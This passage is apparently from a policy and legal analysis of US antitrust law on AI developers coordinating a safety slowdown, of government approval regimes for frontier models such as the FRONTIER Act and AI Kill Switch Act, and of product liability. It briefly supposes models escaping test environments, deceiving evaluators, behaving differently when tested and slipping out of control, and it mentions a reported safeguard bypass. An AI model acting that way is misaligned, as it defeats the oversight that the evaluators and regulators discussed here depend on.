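If a court found that developers had agreed to slow down, they would want to argue that they did so to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and design structures that endangered people.

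The Court held that the possible danger of cheap engineering, which it did not deny, was no defence, because under the rule of reason courts consider only how a restraint affects competition. Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good policy, and anyone who thought it too dangerous for a particular industry had to ask Congress for an exception. The Court relied on this ruling in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it rejected the argument that college sports should be treated more leniently because their rules served social goals.

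Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom is close to the engineering society's argument. The warning may well be true, but under *Professional Engineers* it is an argument to make to Congress, not a defense in an antitrust case.

Developers could argue that safety is something customers buy. If businesses use more AI once they trust it, a common standard might enlarge the market, which counts as a benefit to competition. This argument supports a shared test better than a shared delay, because a company that thinks customers will pay for caution can delay alone and advertise it. Lawyers could also stress the scale of the danger, since the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears would far exceed the harm from a collapsed bridge. A judge might be reluctant to order companies back into a race that could end in catastrophe. But nothing in the 1978 decision makes the answer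 depend on the size of the danger.

### From incident reports to a cap on computing power

**Sharing incident reports** is the safest kind of cooperation. If one developer's model breaks out of its test environment, a description of how it did so helps the others prevent the same thing and need not reveal prices or plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, but it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. A report of a cyberattack by AI agents could qualify, but a report that a model had deceived its evaluators probably would not. The main risk is that details about an unreleased model let a rival work out its release date. Developers can reduce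 this risk by leaving out release dates and commercial plans.

**Common safety tests** carry nearly as little antitrust risk. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's public models in 2025. Felstead thinks joint work on testing would probably fall under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

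**Shared release standards** can also be lawful, depending on who writes them and what the companies promise. Many industries write safety standards together. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code, and the Supreme Court let the verdict against the leading steel producer stand. AI developers could face a similar claim if they wrote a standard that a start-up or a developer of open-weight models could not realistically meet. The legal risk is smaller if an independent body writes the standard and each developer decides for itself whether to follow it. If the developers promise each other not to release a model until it passes, and they know that none will pass for six months, they have agreed to a six-month delay.

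**An agreed delay** makes the per se rule a serious threat. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for coordinated pauses. Whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had adequate precautions. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of four versions. The risk is small if developers pause without any commitment to each other, and there is none if the law requires the pause. It is greatest if the developers sign a contract with each other. In the fourth version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at another company. One company's test result would still stop another company's work, but Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would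 give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason.

If Amodei's embedded evaluators only check whether Anthropic keeps its own promises, they create no agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. But if the same team worked inside both companies and told each when the other planned to speed up, a plaintiff could argue that the companies coordinated through it.

**An agreed cap on training compute**, the computing power a developer uses to train a model, is probably the riskiest agreement. Unlike a delay, which can end once the developers have fixed a particular fault, a cap may last indefinitely and apply to models in which nobody has found a fault. It would limit an input to everything the companies make, including models they use only internally, and could stop a smaller company from overtaking a larger one with a bigger training run. The joint-research act would not help with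 a delay or a cap, because it excludes agreements that restrict the provision of products, as a delayed release does, and generally excludes those that limit a member's other research, as a cap does.

### Ways to get legal cover

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He did not ask it to take part in the companies' discussions. But the antitrust agencies have no general power to waive the Sherman Act. They can say that they will not sue, but that does not stop a private plaintiff from suing. The companies have five main ways to get legal protection.

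| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Effect on private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Usually months, with no fixed deadline | None |
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Months or more; a revision began in February 2026 | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 | The president or a delegate, with a finding by the attorney general | About three months in a 2020 example | Companies get a defence against their claims |
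| Statute | Congress and the president | Months to years | Can bar or limit their claims |
| Government mandate | A legislature, or an agency using powers a legislature gave it | Months to years | No private agreement for them to attack |

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter by describing what it plans to do. The department answers that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable answer, it can change its mind. The process can be quick when the government wants it to be. In March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days. A letter would suit a plan for common tests, where the companies mainly want reassurance, but it would protect an agreed delay poorly because any subscriber could still sue.

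The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what it should cover. The old guidelines would not have helped the leading AI developers much. They offered "safety zones" to competitors with no more than 20% of a market between them, or to joint research that had at least three independent rivals. Together, the leading developers would easily exceed the 20% limit and might well have fewer than three independent rivals in research.

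Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and government officials supervise the meetings. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including those brought by private parties. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for medical supplies in 2020. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

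This is the only route that could protect an agreed delay from private plaintiffs without new legislation. It fits a slowdown awkwardly, since governments have used it to get more of something produced or delivered, and a court might ask how producing less AI helps national defence. The developers could reply that they were protecting the country's networks from a swarm of hostile agents. The bigger obstacle is that the president has to approve, and Trump has called the premise of the slowdown a conspiracy.

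Congress can exempt conduct from antitrust law by statute. At one stage in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information and assistance aimed at preventing harm from frontier models. It proposed protecting developers from damages while still letting the two federal antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft covers safety talks much more clearly than a joint slowdown.

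Felstead proposes amending the joint-research act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers and are transparent, time-limited and open to review. This might not be enough, because the amendment would only move a pause from the per se rule to the rule of reason. Under *Professional Engineers*, courts applying the rule of reason still can't count public safety in the pause's favour. Congress would also have to tell courts to weigh safety, or else exempt the pause from antitrust law.

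If a law requires every developer to wait 60 days, the companies that obey have not agreed on anything with each other. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), which held that landlords were not conspiring when they charged no more than the city's rent control allowed. But the government must set the limit itself. In *California Liquor Dealers v. Midcal* (1980), the Court struck down a system in which wine producers chose resale prices and the state only enforced them. A law that required AI developers to agree on a pace among themselves could fail for the same reason.

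Informal government encouragement would not protect developers from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to support prices and said that federal officials knew about it. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. If the White House merely hosted talks at which developers agreed on a delay, the developers could still be liable. But they can lobby together for a mandate, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint requests to government.

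### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first test of these rules is the consumers' lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed it on 18 September in the federal district court for Northern California, and they want to represent all paying US subscribers to those services. They claim that the alleged agreement will make their subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition.

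According to Huamani, the complaint places most of the coordination on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly replied. The plaintiffs do not oppose safety rules themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, a request the law would protect anyway.

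The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The companies will presumably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*, and on the public statements alone they have a good chance. Altman's and Musk's replies contained no promise to slow down, so they are weak evidence of a conspiracy. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which is hard when the companies have continued to release better models.

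Contacts between the companies could help the plaintiffs more than the essay does. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Cooperation on safety is mostly lawful, but plaintiffs could argue that these contacts also gave the companies a chance to agree on how fast to develop AI. If a judge found that plausible, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages, and the case would become expensive whatever its merits.

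In another case brought by subscribers, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for allegedly forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that in September a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to private arbitration. That case concerned a supplier's terms rather than an agreement between rivals, so it offers little basis for predicting how the new case will end. But the ruling suggests that AI companies cannot count on arbitration to keep subscribers out of court.

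### Whether developers need an exemption

Altman said publicly on the day of the essay that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work to show that its models were safe. Most lawyers who have written about the question seem to agree with him about safety work. In September, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to coordinate than one would think from the argument over a waiver, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

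Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse. They proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had what they would consider real leadership. If existing law already allows such talks, the companies have to explain what else they want an exemption for. They probably want it for a joint slowdown. Existing law does not clearly permit a joint slowdown, so the case against exempting it has to rest on policy.

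Felstead disagrees, arguing that developers need clearer law even for cooperation that is probably legal. He accepts that most joint safety work would survive a challenge, but he worries that a company under commercial pressure will decide against it because the company would share the benefits with its rivals while risking the cost of an investigation or a lawsuit. Events since September only partly support him. OpenAI went ahead with its joint safety work after Amodei's essay, so legal risk had not deterred it. But the companies faced a lawsuit within a week of merely discussing a slowdown in public, which is the sort of cost he had in mind.

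In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and some suggested a business review letter. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another preferred that the government regulate frontier AI directly. In the published answers, only one respondent was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

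The panel was small, and its opposition to an exemption does not mean that its members think an agreed slowdown is legal, since some may think it is illegal and should stay that way. One respondent, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Professional Engineers*, doubted that agencies could balance lost competition against safety, but still preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to correct. Guidance cannot overrule the Court, however. Even if the agencies promised to tolerate a delay on safety grounds, a private plaintiff could still cite the decision against it.

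The agencies have shown no interest in making such a promise. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission criticized the companies' requests on 15 September. He argued that new rules would raise barriers to entry and protect the leading companies from challengers, and that an exemption would then let those companies stop competing with each other, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He was giving a personal opinion and noted that the president sets AI policy, but by October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360.

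Ferguson's objection is stronger against a broad exemption than against a business review of one specific plan, which would create no barrier for anyone else. No developer had asked for such a review when Felstead wrote in 2025. He suggested that developers might fear the department would decline to state its intentions, leaving them more uncertain than before and afraid of an investigation. The administration's remarks since September have given them more reason to expect such a refusal.

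## Government approval before training or release

If a law makes every developer wait, the companies don't have to agree with each other, and those that would prefer not to wait must do so anyway. Many proposals go further than a fixed wait and would have officials examine a new model and decide whether it may go ahead. Sacks derided this as a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. No American statute requires such approval, but in June 2026 the Trump administration forced one company's models off the market and persuaded another to hold back its new model.

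### How an approval process works

An approval requirement has to specify which models it covers. Most proposals decide this by the amount of computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A model's abilities would be a better guide to its danger, but nobody knows them until the model has been tested.

The developer then submits evidence, such as test results and a description of its safeguards. Government staff or outside evaluators check the evidence and may run their own tests. Officials compare the findings with a legal standard, which might be that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, or only that no disaster is imminent. The law usually gives officials a deadline and lets the developer appeal to a court.

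The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. A model with inconclusive results stays off the market if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but can be released if the government has to prove that it is dangerous.

Officials can have more or less power over the outcome, as three examples from other areas of American law show:

- **A licence.** A company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company has to show that the medicine is safe and effective.
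- **A power to object.** A company may start testing an experimental medicine on people 30 days after sending its plans to the FDA, unless the agency tells it to wait.
- **A power to go to court.** Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days. An agency that still wants to stop the merger has to persuade a judge.

Suppose developers submit 15 models a year and an understaffed agency has time to examine 10. If every model needs a licence, the other five stay in the queue, however safe they are. If the agency only has the power to object or go to court, developers can release those five without any government examination. Sacks's joke is therefore a fair criticism of licensing, but it mostly doesn't apply to the weaker powers, which are more likely to fail by letting a dangerous model through.

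### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine a company that ignores its framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to a promise to hold back a dangerous model, at least until the company withdraws the promise. California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere.

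New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Even under that ban, developers would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued if it disagreed.

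The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without the Commission's consent, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. This resembles a power to object, except that it has no deadline and the Commission can use it after release.

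SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois law, do not require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model. Anthropic supported all three because Amodei thought legislators did not yet know enough about the dangers to regulate them more precisely. By June 2026, he thought they knew enough to do so.

### How the administration held back models in June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing scheme. Agencies would develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a version with a 90-day limit in May but rejected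 it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The order ruled out using the scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

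The department had acted after another company reported a way to bypass the models' safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic replied that the method was to ask the model to read some code and find flaws in it, which other public models would do without a bypass. Anthropic added that if the government held every company to this standard, no one could launch a frontier model.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied on export-control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that it had said in published opinions that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada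 sued to overturn the order. But Commerce made exceptions and then withdrew the order, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful.

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first such request before a release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, starting with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". Fortune (2026) noted that the model had not reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own safety policy, because in tests on the Firefox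 and Chrome browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government was apparently using a lower threshold than OpenAI's, or no threshold at all.

After further tests and meetings, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and said that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have refused. But the administration had just taken a competitor's best models off the market with a single letter, so OpenAI had to consider what would happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". That seems a fair description of June, but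 two cases in one month do not show that every later release needed the same clearance.

Sacks disliked these restrictions too. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he recalled Trump's earlier strategy of winning the AI race through innovation and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The administration he advised had already improvised an approval process when he told the companies in September to stop asking for one.

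The administration finished the details of its voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The details were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the scheme covered and who had been allowed to see it. Secrecy makes political misuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It also imagined him holding back one company's model while a competitor his family had invested in released its own.

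Nobody has shown that the administration did anything like this, but suspicion was natural because it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. A published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal would make it easier for a court to detect a president acting out of spite, though they would not prevent it.

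### The proposals for a federal law

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that a qualified outsider test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

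The comparison with aircraft suggests a licence, because an airline cannot carry passengers in a type of aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not certified. The essay lists somewhat weaker powers. Testing would be compulsory and the government could block a model, but the essay does not clearly require developers to wait for approval. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. As The Decoder described it, developers would report on their risks at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies to stop developers from picking the most lenient one.

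By November, Amodei was concerned with training as well as release. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants the government to be able to block risky training, so that it could act before anyone had used the model. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

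No official would judge the model during this wait, so it is not really an approval process. It would delay safe and dangerous models alike, which is wasteful, but it would need little expertise and leave little room for favouritism. Defining a "much stronger" model is difficult, and under a loose definition a company could make a series of small improvements without ever triggering the wait. Lifland's estimate of how far the wait would set back AI research assumed a rule without this loophole.

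Between the two essays, Anthropic circulated a weaker, confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

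Requiring a court order is the best protection against political misuse, because the government has to produce evidence before it can act. The process can also be fast, since a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day. But the developer holds most of the evidence, so the government might not know enough to bring a case unless evaluators already inside the company must report their findings to it.

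The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with four colleagues. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a private verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed, and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The process would then run as follows:

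1. The verifier assesses whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A poor assessment does not by itself stop the model.
2. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
3. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding.
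4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

A developer that violates an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Developers would not ordinarily need permission, so the bill is less like a licensing system than the proposal in Amodei's June essay. But the Secretary could act before having to defend the decision, which would give the government more power than Anthropic's draft.

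The scope of this emergency power depends on the word "imminent". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A Secretary could argue that a model that might cause such harm next year already presents the risk today. A judge might well read the bill more narrowly, but the definition gives the government more discretion than one would expect from an emergency power.

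The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to be a response to the events of June, but it may not fully address them. Commerce had justified its letter by the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and it could give the same reason again and argue that the limit did not apply.

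Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It contains no approval process. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill's revenue threshold is $500 million a year from such a model and that the maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day.

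The department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026) described in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, that could include quite minor mishaps, depending on what counts as risky. Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that such proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. A shutdown order also would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

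| Proposal | Power over a model | Test for stopping it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | Government can block or reverse release after compulsory testing | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Proposal |
| Amodei's November principles | Government can block training; fixed wait before a model helps build the next | Risky training; no test for the wait | Early outline |
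| Anthropic's leaked bill | Government can ask a court to block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Draft, to be revised |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Loss of control | Introduced in the House, not passed |

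The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in September. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that they could pass a bill but that the White House might not welcome it. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's own plan had so far been poorly received outside Anthropic.

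### Whether approval would protect the leading companies

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture combines the complaint that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves with the complaint that the rules, whoever wrote them, would hurt smaller competitors more.

Some evidence supports the complaint about who writes the rules. Anthropic drafted its own bill, and OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan gave far more detail on how federal law would displace state law than on how to measure risk, set thresholds or assess models. A company that mainly wanted relief from state regulation might write a plan like that. Anthropic's June framework would have displaced state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict, but Anthropic seems to have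 been less careful in its October draft. Legislators can still take a company's advice without adopting its wording, and the two House bills give the government powers that a company acting only in its own interest would be unlikely to request.

The strength of the complaint about cost depends on the thresholds. The Office of Rep. Obernolte responded that the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would need a licensed verifier. Annual compliance audits would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the same period. If an audit cost $20 million, three annual audits would add 6% to the spending of a developer that had spent $1 billion, and 0.6% to that of one that had spent $10 billion.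 The burden is proportionally heavier for the smaller company, as the critics say, but it would probably not ruin a company that can already raise a billion dollars.

High thresholds could also leave dangerous models uncovered. A developer that has spent $10 billion but earned little would not need a verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country. As training methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may match today's frontier models. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

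The independence of the evaluators matters as much as the size of the companies. Sacks objected that METR is too close to Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding, and it could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Sacks could therefore accept this part of the bill without accepting the emergency orders. But the developer would still choose the verifier, so the system for assigning evaluators in Anthropic's June framework would guard better against capture.

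### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Independent evaluators have already started work without a law requiring it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI said each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

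Each company alone can stop its own releases. The evaluators can publish a warning, and a company that ignores it may lose customers or staff, or lose a later lawsuit. This gives the evaluators real influence over a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but they have access only as long as the company consents. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to the records and a duty to alert an official who could suspend the model.

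The White House had endorsed a similar idea on 29 September in its Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control over advanced AI. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord does not give the government or an evaluator the power to stop a release, and because it has no legal force, a developer could legally disregard it. After June, though, a developer might hesitate to disregard a White House request.

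### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

An approval process depends on good tests, and aviation has unusually good ones. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers check this by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the risk from those rates, instead of flying an aircraft for billions of hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

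No one can do this calculation for a frontier model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. Evaluators have to test the whole model and count the failures. Suppose they run 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and see no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model then has 100 million conversations a day, the test result is still consistent with as many as 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The real risk is higher because attackers look for questions that work and share them, rather than choosing questions at random. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

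Medicines are harder to predict than aircraft parts, so drug regulators rely on experiments. Researchers give the medicine to one randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, then compare the results. This works partly because patients in the trial resemble later patients and nobody is trying to make the medicine fail. It also takes time. Amodei wrote in an essay that a medicine usually takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory process, and complained that drug regulation would be too slow for the discoveries AI will bring. Evaluators of a frontier model would have only weeks, because the model is out of date within months.

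Officials would also need expertise that the government has only begun to build. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 in June, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that the center has no legal authority to regulate. It argued that the center doesn't need any, because it could develop shared testing methods while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. Private verifiers would also help, since they can pay experts more than the civil service can. But if officials can't check the verifiers' work, they have in effect let the verifiers decide.

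Aviation shows that this danger exists even where the tests are good. The FAA had long let manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. Under that system, it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules. Flying nevertheless remained very safe, so the risks of delegation justify supervising the evaluators closely rather than abandoning approval.

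The comparison works best for cybersecurity. Evaluators can give a model a real browser and see whether it produces a working attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The result gives officials definite evidence for a decision, though it does not measure how much damage criminals would do with the model. Loss of control, which worries Amodei at least as much, has no comparable test. An honest regulator could approve almost nothing if developers had to prove that a model would never escape their control, but if the burden were on the government to prove that it would, there might be no proof until the first disaster. A fixed wait avoids this problem because nobody has to prove anything, but it helps only if researchers use the time to find better tests or safer methods.

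## How a product-liability claim over a model's output works

Sacks would use lawsuits instead of government approval. Most American product-liability suits over AI models so far have been against chatbot makers for suicides and other harm to users, and no jury appears to have decided one. The closest thing to a precedent at trial is a pair of 2026 verdicts against social-media companies.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

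Tort law is mostly state law, so the details vary. In general, a plaintiff who relies on strict liability must prove that the defendant was in the business of supplying a product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the harm. The harm must usually be an injury to a person or property. Claims are harder to win when the loss is purely financial or involves a third party's crime.

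A "win" in one of these cases means different things at different stages. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that all the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would, each side can demand the other's documents. On a later motion for summary judgment, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence. If it could, the case can go to a jury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that most claims never get that far because the parties settle. A settlement leaves the legal questions open.

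### Product, service or speech

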